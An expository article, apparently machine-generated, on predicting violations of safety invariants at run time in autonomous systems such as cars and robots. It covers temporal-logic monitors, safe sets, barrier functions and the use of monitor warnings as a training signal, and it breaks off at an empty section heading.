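# Predicting violations of safety invariants at run time and using the warnings to train autonomous systems

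## Invariants, monitors and the idea of learning from warnings

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions while it runs, such as a driverless car, a drone or a trading program. Its designers give it goals, along with invariants, which are rules that must hold in every state the system reaches. A monitor is a program that observes the running system and checks whether a stated property, such as an invariant, holds. A predictive monitor predicts whether a violation is coming, so its warning can stop the dangerous action. The warning can also serve as a training signal for the component that chose the action, so that it learns to choose differently.

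A car driving straight at a wall illustrates most of the difficulties in predicting violations and learning from warnings. The car's state consists of its distance d from the wall and its speed v. Ten times a second, the car accelerates, coasts or brakes. Its goal is to park close to the wall without wasting time, and its invariant is d > 0.

### "Never" and "eventually"

The difference between an invariant such as "never touch the wall" and a requirement such as "reach the parking space eventually" matters when building a monitor. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes this difference precise. It treats an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of executions that comply with it. A property is a safety property if every execution that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy it, so something bad has happened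 at an identifiable point and can't be repaired. A property is a liveness property if every finite opening stretch has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so the good thing can still happen. The paper proves that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "park by the wall without touching it" combines "never touch the wall" with "eventually park by the wall". An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property, because a single bad state is enough to violate it.

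A monitor outputs a verdict, which in Bollig's (2026) lecture notes *Runtime Verification* can be true, false, or a question mark for "undecided". Fischer (2025) points out in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* that for many liveness properties the verdict is always "undecided", because no finite run can show whether the property holds. For an invariant, one bad state makes the verdict false for good, but no number of good states makes it true, because the next state may be bad. A monitor that reads only d therefore outputs "undecided" until the system hits the wall and "false" on impact. These verdicts are correct, but the monitor is useless because it gives no warning before the collision.

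Such a monitor lacks information about how the run can continue. Bollig gives a small example of how that information helps. A system emits the signal p for a while, then emits either r or an error e, and then emits p for ever. The property is that no error ever occurs. While only p has appeared, the verdict has to be "undecided". Once r appears, the monitor can output "true", because the model of the system contains no run in which an error follows r. Likewise, if every continuation from the car's present state ends in the wall, a violation is already inevitable, even though d is still positive. A warning at that point comes too late to help, so a useful monitor has to react one decision earlier, when the proposed action would carry the car into such a state and some other action would not.

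### Why not check everything beforehand?

A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to an action, and today it is usually a trained neural network. If engineers could prove before the car left the factory that its policy never leads to d = 0, there would be little need for a monitor. The classical tool for such proofs is model checking, which explores every state of a model of the system. Mallozzi (2018), in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, explains that some systems are too complex for model checking, and that checking at run time can handle large systems but covers only the execution in progress rather than all the behaviour of the model.

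Neural networks make the scaling problem worse. *Safety monitoring of deep reinforcement learning agents* classes the formal verification of a learned policy as NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case, and adds that testing alone gives no guarantee. Specialised verification tools compete every year, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition's largest network has 138 million parameters, but it classifies images rather than controlling a system. In the vision transformer benchmark, tools must determine whether a given image keeps its label under any change of up to 1/255 in each pixel. Its proposers cut the networks down to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify. The controllers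 are smaller still. A benchmark on collision avoidance uses networks with about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, and one on keeping a simulated quadrotor stable lists 275 parameters.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to drive from sensor data, finds that formal verification of their driving policies is much less developed than benchmark testing.

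Faster tools would solve only part of the problem, because a proof about the car also requires a model of the road, the brakes and other road users. Bollig notes that such a model may contain behaviour that never occurs in reality, so a verdict reached beforehand can be misleading. The policy may also change after the proof. According to *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), developers update learned components too often to recertify the full control loop each time.

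Checking in advance is still useful. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), a computationally heavy offline analysis, run once, certifies the policy's decision module on one part of its input space. A run-time check covers the rest and intervenes only when it finds an action unsafe.

### Observing, judging, enforcing

People use the word "monitor" for programs that do different jobs. In *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues distinguish three: collecting data about a run and passing it on, judging whether the run complies with a property, and enforcing the property by sending commands that keep the system from violating it. In the car, the first kind of monitor would log d and v, the second would raise an alarm, and the third would apply the brakes.

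It helps to keep judging and enforcing separate because they fail differently. A program that only judges can be wrong without affecting how the car moves. A program that enforces needs a substitute for any action it refuses, and for a car at speed, doing nothing is usually a bad one. The substitute usually comes from a backup controller, which is simple and trusted and takes over when the policy's action looks unsafe. A monitor that also replaces unsafe actions is a safety filter. Other authors use "shield", "run time assurance" or "safety envelope" for much the same thing.

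### How a policy learns

The learning method in most of this work is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the learner, or agent, observes a state and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. For the car, suppose the reward is +10 for stopping within a metre of the wall, −10 for hitting it, and a small cost for every step that passes. Nobody tells the car when to brake. The algorithm adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

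G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives examples of its effect. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead. For the car, a crash 20 steps away then adds about −3.6 to the return of the present action, and a crash 50 steps away adds only about −0.8. Small immediate gains can therefore outweigh a distant crash.

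One widely used algorithm, Q-learning, shows how bad news travels. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. When the car hits the wall, the −10 changes the estimate for the last action before impact. The mistake probably came several steps earlier, when the car accelerated instead of braking. In this basic form of the update, the penalty reaches that earlier choice only one step at a time over repeated runs, so the car has to crash repeatedly. A penalty given with a warning, at the moment of the bad choice, could in principle prevent most of these crashes.

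Learning also requires exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A common scheme picks a random action with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.1 and ten decisions a second, the car takes a random action about once a second, including when it is near the wall. These actions do no harm in a simulator, but on a road they are a good reason to have a safety filter during training as well as afterwards.

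Once a filter is in place, the difference between on-policy and off-policy learning matters. On-policy methods learn from actions that the current policy chose, while off-policy methods can learn from actions that came from other sources. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, mentions human demonstrators and conventional controllers as possible sources, and describes on-policy methods as simpler and generally more reliable. If the policy proposes "accelerate" and the filter substitutes "brake", an off-policy method can use the record of what the car did as it stands. For an on-policy method, the data no longer match the policy that is supposed to have produced them.

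### The proposal from Chalmers

*Combining machine-learning with invariants assurance techniques for autonomous systems* (Mallozzi, 2017), a two-page doctoral symposium paper, proposed moving part of the safety checking to run time and using the warnings to train the system. Designers cannot foresee every situation an autonomous system will encounter, but its safety requirements must hold whatever it learns. In the proposed design, a reinforcement learner would make the decisions, a predictive monitor would check them against the invariants, and the learner would use the monitor's feedback to improve. Mallozzi planned to try this on miniature vehicles and then on real ones.

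A year later Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018), in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, worked the plan out as an architecture named WiseML. This was a four-page vision paper without an implementation; an experiment followed in 2019, in simulated grid worlds. The designer supplies goals, which become reward functions, and a separate list of invariants. For a driving agent the goals might be to stay in the middle of the lane and hold the desired speed, and the invariants to keep a certain distance from other vehicles and not to leave the road. The system then repeats a cycle:

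1. It reads the state of the environment through its input variables. The learner receives this information, and so does the monitor, which uses it to keep an abstract model of the situation up to date.
2. The learner proposes an action.
3. The monitor evaluates the effect of that action on the abstract model, before anything happens in the world.
4. If the evaluation shows no violation, the action goes ahead. If it shows one, an enforcer blocks the action.
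5. After a block, the monitor sends feedback to a reward-shaping component, which works it into the learner's reward.

If the car is moving fast, ten metres from the wall, and its policy proposes "accelerate", the monitor simulates that action in its model, predicts that d will reach zero, and blocks the action. The car has not crashed, but the learner receives a penalty much as if it had done something wrong, and over many such episodes it should stop proposing the action. Mallozzi and colleagues write that the monitor "plays the role of a teacher". They leave fairly open what the car does instead of accelerating, though they suggest that the system might switch to a safety mode.

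The blocking in WiseML follows an older pattern, in which a proposed action is inspected and then admitted, modified or rejected. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* traces this pattern to the Simplex architecture and describes it as increasingly common, with language-model planners among the components whose actions are checked. The feedback in step 5 is the more distinctive half of WiseML. Blocking is meant to keep the car from hitting the wall, while feedback is meant to produce a policy that needs less blocking, and either could succeed while the other failed.

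One of the paper's examples of an invariant is that a car with its left signal on must eventually turn left. This is a liveness property, so no finite run can show a violation of it. The paper also gives a version in which the car must turn within ten seconds, which can be seen to fail at a specific moment. The paper is also somewhat inconsistent about how much the monitor can guarantee. The stated aim is to ensure that learned decisions do not break the invariants, but the paper describes the monitor as blocking actions that will "most probably" break them, and acknowledges that monitors cannot predict exactly how the system will behave.

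Mallozzi and colleagues raised two further concerns themselves, and addressing one can worsen the other. A thorough monitor may be so slow that the situation has changed by the time it produces a result. In their example, a monitor has to determine whether a car can cross an intersection within two seconds while the traffic light turns red, allowing for what other road users might do. If the monitor takes half a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second has already travelled ten metres. A simpler monitor is fast enough but may be wrong. For instance, a check that a pedestrian is clear of the road should account for the size of whatever the pedestrian is carrying, which takes more time. The researchers conclude that engineers have to choose the learner and the monitor together.

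A monitor's wrong verdicts do more harm when they are also used to train the policy. A false alarm that makes a filter brake delays the car briefly, but if the alarm also enters the reward, it shifts the policy away from a good action until later experience corrects it.

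## Stating an invariant so that a violation can be recognised early

A program cannot check a rule such as "never touch the wall" until someone has written it as a formula, and the choice of formula affects how early a violation can be recognised. The formula is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. LTL formulas are built from conditions that are true or false at each step, such as "the light is on". G A means that A holds at every step from now on, F A that A holds now or at some later step, and X A that A holds at the next step. A U B means that A holds until B does, and that B eventually holds. A W B means the same, except that B may never hold.

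### Four patterns

Engineers rarely need to write such formulas from scratch. In the late 1990s Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett analysed 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and catalogued eight recurring patterns. Mallozzi and colleagues use four patterns in WiseML, whose simulated robot crosses a grid of rooms with water, doors and light switches.

| Pattern | Formula | Example | Can a finite run violate it? |
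|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬A | The robot never steps into water | Yes, at the first such step |
| Universality | G A | The light is always on | Yes, when the light is first off |
| Precedence | ¬B W A | The robot does not enter a room before the light has come on | Yes, on entering before then |
| Response | G (A → F B) | Whenever the robot finds a closed door, it eventually opens it | No |

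Response, unlike the others, is a liveness property, so no finite run can violate it. WiseML instead requires the reaction in the next step, replacing F B with X B, so that a violation can be detected immediately. This is reasonable in the grid, where a robot facing a door can always open it immediately. A deadline of a few seconds suits a car better, because a car cannot always stop within one step.

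The precedence pattern shows how easily a formula can differ from its description in words. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the pattern as a check that A has become true in the past, but they print the formula with an extra "always" in front, as G (¬B W A), which is stricter because it allows B only at steps where A holds. Suppose the light comes on (A) at step 3 and goes off at step 4, and the robot enters (B) at step 5. This run satisfies the description but violates the printed formula. The stricter rule is probably better for a robot that cannot see in the dark, but a designer should choose it deliberately.

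Wording also matters for the absence pattern. In WiseML, condition A is "the robot faces water and proposes to move forward" rather than "the robot is in water". Since A refers to the proposed action, the monitor can detect the violation one step before the robot enters the water, without any further prediction. This works because the monitor can tell what the action will do by checking only the next cell. But for the car approaching a wall, the consequences of accelerating may take several steps to appear.

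### Why a monitor needs "undecided"

The next step is to turn the formula into an automaton, a machine that changes state with each observation and outputs the verdict attached to its current state. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) gives the example of a program that must not start parallel threads before it has finished initialising, written ¬spawn U init. The three-state monitor begins in "undecided" and moves permanently to "false" if a thread starts too early, or to "true" if initialisation comes first. With only two verdicts, the monitor would have to output "true" or "false" before any observation justified either.

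A general procedure builds such monitors automatically. It constructs one automaton for the formula and another for its negation, and finds the states from which each can still accept an infinite run. The monitor follows both automata as the system runs, and returns "false" if no continuation can satisfy the formula, "true" if no continuation can violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. It therefore gives the earliest verdict that the formula and the observations alone can justify. In *General Anticipatory Runtime Verification*, Hipler, Kallwies and colleagues use "anticipation" to mean the ability to give a verdict as soon as it is inevitable.

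In the worst case, the number of states in the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues found no such growth when they tried the procedure on 97 formulas from real specifications in the pattern catalogue. The larger problem was that 43 of the formulas produced a monitor with a single state, which always outputs "undecided". Designers evidently write many requirements that no finite run can show to be satisfied or violated.

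One remedy is to divide "undecided" in two. *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, an earlier paper by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, proposes the verdicts true, possibly true, possibly false and false. Where the three-valued verdict is "undecided", the monitor evaluates the formula as if the run had ended at that moment. For "every request is eventually granted", an outstanding request gives "possibly false", and the verdict returns to "possibly true" once the system grants it. An operator learns that a request is outstanding, but not whether the system will ever grant it.

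Fischer drops the "undecided" verdict and has the monitor output true or false with a confidence score. The method assumes that the system moves between finitely many states with fixed but unknown probabilities, and it requires a known lower bound on those probabilities. The monitor constructs the model of the system most likely to have produced the moves seen so far. The property holds in that model with probability either 0 or 1, which determines the verdict. The confidence score reflects how much less likely the observations would be under any system with the opposite verdict. Fischer proves that the verdict is eventually correct and that confidence then grows without limit. An early verdict can still be wrong, so the method is a poor trigger for emergency braking.

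Sometimes the formula contains enough information for an early verdict. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, give the property "x rises at every step, and x equals 2 at some point". After the values 0 and 1, the property is "currently violated", because 2 may come next. After 0 and 3, it is "permanently violated", because x would have to fall to reach 2. After each observation, their monitor rewrites the formula into what must still hold and checks whether any continuation can satisfy it. In tests on formulas without arithmetic, this method handled 18% more cases than an automaton-based method, which ran out of time on large formulas but was about twice as fast where both succeeded. With arithmetic, the rewriting method was faster and handled more cases, though no method can solve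 every arithmetic case.

### Adding a model of the system

The formula G (d > 0) does not describe how cars move. To account for this, Leucker's *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* considers only continuations that a model of the system allows. The verdict is "false" if all of them violate the property, "true" if all satisfy it, and "undecided" otherwise. The construction is the same as above, except that it first combines each of the two automata with the model.

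To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose the car decides once a second. At each step, its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it then travels towards the wall at the new speed until the next step. The car starts 12 metres from the wall at 3 metres per second.

| Step | Action | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Ordinary monitor | Predictive monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 3 | 12 | undecided | undecided |
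| 1 | coast | 3 | 9 | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | accelerate | 4 | 5 | undecided | violated |
| 3 | brake | 3 | 2 | undecided | violated |
| 4 | brake | 2 | 0 | violated | violated |

At step 2, even the hardest possible braking carries the car 3 metres in the next step and 2 metres in the one after, which covers the 5 metres to the wall. Every other continuation is at least as bad, so the predictive monitor outputs "violated" two steps before the collision. To prevent the collision, the monitor has to apply the same calculation to the acceleration proposed at step 1, when braking would still stop the car 6 metres short of the wall.

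The model need not be exact, but it must include everything the real system can do. Leucker calls such a model an over-approximation. At one extreme, it is identical to the system, and the monitor has to solve the whole model-checking problem before the first step. At the other, it allows any sequence of observations, and the monitor works like an ordinary one. In the car example, suppose cautious engineers are unsure of the brakes and allow for a speed reduction of up to 2 metres per second at each step. The model then includes a way to stop from step 2, and even from step 3, so the verdict stays "undecided" until impact and the monitor gives no early warning. A model that omits something the real system can do produces false alarms. If the real brakes can reduce speed by 2 metres per second at each step but the model allows only 1, the monitor outputs "violated" at step 2 although the car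 could stop 3 metres short.

If a run departs from the model, the model allows no continuations of it. It is then trivially true that every continuation satisfies the property and that every continuation violates it, so the verdict is meaningless. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) guards against this by first sending each event to a program that compares it with the model and rejects the run if the event does not fit. Only runs that pass go on to the predictive monitor, which uses the same model. The model is written in Communicating Sequential Processes, a notation that describes a system by the order in which events can happen.

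They tested the tool on a rover that inspects waypoints in a simulated nuclear waste store. The model requires the rover to return to the entrance and abort after an orange or red radiation reading. In one scenario with a red reading, the verdict on "the mission will be completed" became false at event 9, and the abort came at event 11. An ordinary monitor could never output "false" for this property, because it is a liveness property. The model also let the tool reach a verdict of true on a response property, "a hazardous reading is eventually followed by an abort", one event before the abort. The largest gain was eight events, on a mission without hazards, where "every waypoint gets a visit" became true at the last waypoint. When the rover carried on despite a red reading, the tool rejected the run at the first illegal event, with no advance warning.

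These predictions concern the course of a mission, and they hold only while the rover behaves as its model describes, so they don't cover a skidding wheel or a faulty sensor. Ferrando and colleagues report that the tool took 1.84 milliseconds per event across 27 rover runs, but on artificial, densely connected models it took about 66 milliseconds with 100 states and about 700 with 200. A car that makes ten decisions a second could use the tool with the 100-state model, but with the 200-state model the tool would fall about seven decisions behind.

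### Measuring the margin

A true-or-false condition treats a car 2.1 metres from an obstacle like one 50 metres away. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with measured quantities and can attach time limits to its operators, such as "within the next ten seconds". It also provides a number, the robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2023), in *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees*, describe it as the amount of disturbance a run can take before the verdict changes. The rules follow the structure of the formula:

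- For a condition such as d > 2, the robustness is the margin, d − 2.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's robustness.
- "A and B" takes the minimum of the two values, and "A or B" the maximum.
- "Always A" takes the minimum over the time steps, and "eventually A" the maximum.

For the property "always stay more than 2 metres away" and the distances 6.0, 4.5, 3.1, 2.4 and 3.0 metres, the margins are 4.0, 2.5, 1.1, 0.4 and 1.0. The robustness is the smallest margin, 0.4. If the fourth distance had been 1.7 metres, the robustness would have been −0.3. A second property, "be more than 5 metres away at some point", has a robustness of 1.0 on the original run, which comes from the first distance. The robustness of the two properties together is the smaller of 0.4 and 1.0, which is 0.4.

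Because the score is a minimum over the run, a run that comes as close as 2.4 metres only once gets the same score as one that stays at 2.4 metres throughout. Combining margins in different units requires choosing a scale, because 0.4 metres and 0.4 metres per second are not otherwise comparable.

Robustness describes only the part of the run it is computed on, so a positive value does not predict that the invariant will hold later. Shrinking margins give some warning, but simple extrapolation from them can mislead. In the example, the third margin was 1.4 lower than the second. A monitor that assumed another fall of that size would have predicted a fourth margin of −0.3 and raised a false alarm. Statistical methods can instead learn from recorded runs to predict future robustness, and designers can also build rewards from the same formulas.

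### When the state is a camera image

All these formulas require a known distance from the wall. Many newer robots act directly on camera images, and a condition like "the gripper is holding the object" would need a separate detector, which can be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) replaces the detector with a comparison of images. A pretrained neural network converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar scenes lie close together. The engineer supplies reference images of, say, an object that the gripper has not grasped. The condition "the object is not grasped" then holds when the current embedding is within a threshold distance of a reference embedding. Temporal operators and robustness apply as before.

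In one example, the property requires that the object always remain ungrasped, and the threshold is 0.409. Four successive frames lie at distances of 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427 from the nearest reference. Subtracting each distance from the threshold gives three positive margins and a final one of about −0.02, which makes the robustness of the whole sequence negative. The gripper has grasped the object in the fourth frame.

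The monitor's detections depend on its distance threshold, which can be set in two ways. The first is to choose the value with the best F1 score on labelled runs, where F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are right) with recall (the share of true cases detected). The second is conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a guaranteed margin. It records the largest distance at which the condition held in each labelled run, then picks a threshold high enough to cover most of these distances. With 40 runs and an error level of 10%, the threshold is the 37th smallest of the 40 recorded distances. If new runs resemble the old ones, the monitor has at least a 90% chance of detecting every true case in a new run.

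Kapoor and colleagues first tested the method on 100 runs of a simulated car that moves at constant speed and only steers. The F1 scores were between 0.80 and 0.85 for reaching a goal, avoiding an obstacle zone, and doing both together. The monitor identified the order of two goals correctly in every test run. The conformal threshold raised recall for the goal from 0.83 to 0.93 but lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. It did not help with the obstacle zone, where a missed detection matters most, as recall was 0.92 with the conformal threshold and 0.94 with the F1 threshold. A generous threshold is cautious near an obstacle, where it produces extra alarms, but near a goal it can make the monitor report an arrival that has not happened.

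On three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method had an average F1 score of 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two other embedding-based monitors. Its score on the hardest task, sorting blocks, was 0.593. On real recordings of robot arms, it averaged 0.813, while a small vision-language model from 2024 averaged 0.390. The method identified the order of the phases in four of five recordings and failed on the fifth, whose phases were too similar for the network to distinguish. The alarms in these tests also came only once an image matched or failed to match the references. To warn earlier, the monitor would need a model that predicts the embeddings of images the camera has not yet taken.

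## Predicting violations with a model of the system

A monitor must use a model of the system to determine which states still leave a way to stay safe, so that it can warn before a collision becomes inevitable. For a car approaching a wall, this depends on both speed and distance. A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, so a collision is already inevitable if it is 8 metres from the wall.

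### The safe set

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a) metres. At 10 m/s and 5 m/s² that makes 2 seconds and 10 metres. At 20 m/s the car needs 40 metres, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. The car can therefore avoid the wall as long as

d ≥ v²/(2a)

Here d is the distance to a line just in front of the wall, so the car may stop exactly at d = 0. The states that satisfy the inequality form the car's safe set.

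*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) gives an exact definition of the safe set for systems in general. A set of states is controlled-invariant if some policy keeps the system inside it forever, under every outcome possible in the model. The safe set is the largest controlled-invariant set that contains no failure state.

The words "for ever" matter because a weaker definition requires only an action after which the next state still obeys the invariant. The doomed car at 8 metres would meet that definition, since a tenth of a second later it is still about 7 metres from the wall. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of this weaker kind, although the tests it then describes check states further ahead.

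A safety filter interferes earlier than it has to if it uses a controlled-invariant set smaller than the largest one. For example, if an engineer assumes gentle braking of 2.5 m/s², the resulting set is also controlled-invariant, but it requires 20 metres at 10 m/s, so the filter interferes twice as far from the wall as necessary. Oh and colleagues call a safety filter perfect, or least restrictive, if it passes every action that keeps the system in the largest safe set and replaces every other action with one that does.

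Suppose the car is 11.5 metres from the line and travelling at 10 m/s. It chooses an action ten times a second, and its policy always proposes to coast. One step of coasting would leave it 10.5 metres from the line, which is more than the 10 metres it needs to stop, so the filter allows the action. A second step would leave only 9.5 metres, so the filter blocks the action and brakes. The car is then 9.525 metres from the line at 9.5 m/s and needs 9.025 metres to stop.

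This calculation assumes that the brakes respond instantly. If 0.3 seconds pass between the sensor reading and braking, the car travels another 3 metres first, and the last useful warning comes at 13 metres instead of 10. If the car is accelerating at 2 m/s² during the delay, the warning has to come at 14.3 metres. If the brakes might slow the car by as little as 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 metres to stop, or 15.5 if it also travels at constant speed during the delay. Engineers usually handle this uncertainty by giving the model a range of possible errors and requiring safety under all of them, which makes the filter more cautious.

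The main methods differ mostly in how much of the work they do before the system runs.

| Method | Input | Computation while running | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored safe set | Model, invariant, limits on actions | Test whether the next state lies in the set | Safe or unsafe | The offline calculation explodes as variables are added |
| Reachability analysis | The same, plus the worst disturbances | Look up the value of the next state | The best margin still attainable | The same |
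| Barrier function | A function h that meets three conditions | Calculate how fast each action would lower h | The range of permitted actions | Somebody has to find a valid h |
| Backup simulation | Model and backup controller | Simulate the backup from the next state | Safe or unsafe | The result depends on the quality of the backup |
| Model predictive safety filter | Model, horizon, safe end set | Search for a safe sequence of actions | A corrected action | Heavy computation at every step |

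### Computing the set in advance

The standard way to compute a safe set is to start with every state that obeys the invariant, remove the states from which no action leads to a state in the set, and repeat until there are no more states to remove.

The simplified car from the prediction table illustrates the rounds. Its brakes reduce its speed by 1 metre per second at each one-second step, and reaching d = 0 again counts as a collision. At 4 metres per second, the first round removes all distances up to 3 metres, because even a braking car covers 3 metres in the next step. The second round removes distances up to 5 metres, and the third up to 6. The fourth removes nothing more at this speed. The predictive monitor gave its first "violated" verdict at a speed of 4 metres per second and a distance of 5 metres, a state that the second round removes.

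Reachability analysis gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. Let g(s) be the margin in state s, such as the distance to the wall. The value V(s) is the smallest margin that will occur in the rest of the run if the system acts as well as possible and the disturbances are as bad as possible:

V(s) = min { g(s), max over actions of [ min over disturbances of V(s′) ] }

Here s′ is the next state. The program applies this rule to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. (In continuous time the rule becomes a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, and the method often goes by that name.) The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more. In signal temporal logic, V is the best robustness still attainable for "the margin is never negative". For the car, the best action is full braking, so V = d − v²/(2a). At 10 m/s, V is 5 metres at a distance of 15 metres and −2 metres at a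 distance of 8 metres.

Checking a state against the stored result takes very little time, but calculating that result beforehand is difficult when the system has many variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 cells. A drone has about twelve variables for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation, so it needs 10²⁴ cells. Neural networks can approximate V without a grid, and Oh and colleagues list applications from walking robots to air traffic control and car racing. But a network can be wrong about a state, so the calculation alone no longer provides the guarantee.

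### Many small sets instead of one

In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026) avoid the large calculation by splitting it up. Their robot patrols an area with several parts. Each part has an "uncertainty", a number that shrinks while the robot observes the part and grows otherwise. The invariant is that no part's uncertainty exceeds its limit.

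Nenchev and Sotiriadis compute a separate invariant set for each part. Each set covers the robot's position, its velocity and that part's uncertainty, whereas a single set would have to cover all the uncertainties together. The monitor raises an alarm if the current state lies outside any of these sets, and it reports which part is at risk. It needs no access to the robot's navigation software.

Even division into two parts saves a lot of time. The single set had 610 flat-sided pieces and took 3,319 seconds to compute on a laptop, while the two small sets had 12 and 18 pieces and took 2.4 and 3.4 seconds. Checking a state took 1 millisecond with the single set and 0.03 milliseconds with the small sets.

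The paper proves that the small sets, checked together, give exactly the same verdicts as the large one, under three assumptions:

- Each part's uncertainty depends only on its own previous value and on whether the robot is observing that part. Smoke that drifts across several parts of a burning forest would break this assumption, and engineers would have to merge those parts into one larger calculation.
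- The large and small calculations use the same area and the same range of robot velocities.
- They also use the same rules for when the robot observes a part, and the same bounds on how fast uncertainty grows and shrinks.

The paper calls the monitor sound, meaning that it raises no false alarms, and complete, meaning that it misses nothing. Both properties are relative to the large set. If the model of the robot is wrong, the large set is wrong too, and the small sets reproduce its errors.

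The proof also relies on an unusual definition of a safe set. The ordinary definition requires only that some action keeps the system inside the set, but Nenchev and Sotiriadis require that every velocity the robot might choose does so. Numbers from their two-part example show why the proof needs this. The limit on uncertainty is 4, and an unobserved part's uncertainty grows by 15% per step. Suppose both uncertainties are 3.0 and the robot is midway between the parts, two steps from each. It can reach either part in time, with that part's uncertainty peaking at 3.97, but the other part's uncertainty reaches 4.56 one step later, before the robot can get there. Under the ordinary definition, each small set would contain this state, so the monitor would report no problem even though one part's uncertainty is bound to exceed the limit.

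The stricter definition removes this problem but seems far too strict for a patrol. A robot that is allowed to choose any velocity could stay in one corner forever, and the uncertainty of the other parts would then exceed any limit. Taken literally, the definition excludes every state with some uncertainty. The computed sets are not empty, so the calculation must relax the definition somewhere, perhaps because the algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. It is therefore unclear how far the theorem applies to the sets the monitor used.

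Those sets did work in a small trial, in which a four-wheeled robot patrolled a labyrinth of ten parts. The single large set was too big to compute for this labyrinth, but each small set took between 111 and 154 seconds to compute, and checking all ten took 0.3 milliseconds per step. The researchers made the patrol fail by having the robot loiter and neglect two parts. The monitor raised its alarm before the uncertainties reached their limits, identified the right parts and gave no false alarms. Three trials per configuration gave similar results. The researchers compared the monitor only with a rule that reacts when the limit is reached, which can never give advance warning. A simple extrapolation of each uncertainty would have been a harder test, since an unobserved part's uncertainty grows at a steady rate.

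### Barrier functions

A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and the system counts as safe while that number is zero or more. To be valid, h has to meet three conditions:

1. h is zero or more in every state from which the system may start.
2. h is negative in every state that violates the invariant.
3. Wherever h is zero or more, some available action keeps it from falling faster than k × h per second, where k is a positive constant chosen by the designer.

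As h approaches zero, the third condition allows it to fall only more and more slowly, and at zero the condition does not allow it to fall at all. A system that starts with h at zero or more and always takes a permitted action therefore never reaches a violation.

For the car, h = d − v²/(2a) works. It is negative whenever the car is past the line, and the car has to start with enough room to stop. Let u be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. Since d falls at v metres per second, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/a). Full braking, u = −a, makes this zero, so the third condition holds everywhere. Rearranging the condition gives a limit on the acceleration:

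u ≤ a(kh/v − 1)

With k = 1 and a speed of 10 m/s, the limit tightens as the wall gets closer:

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

The car has to stop accelerating at 20 metres and brake at half strength at 15, whereas a filter based on the safe set alone would not intervene until just before 10. A larger k makes the car brake later.

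Setting h = d would break the third condition, because at d = 0 and 10 m/s, h falls at 10 metres per second whatever the brakes do. The right correction is easy to find for a car but not for a walking robot. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that constructing a barrier function takes knowledge of the system's dynamics or data collected beforehand. They add that most barrier functions assume continuous time, although computers act in steps, and that the method may require an action that the system cannot carry out. For example, if a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the car at 10 metres cannot brake at the required 5 m/s², so h starts to fall at 4 metres per second, and the car would need 16.7 metres to stop.

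### Simulating the backup controller

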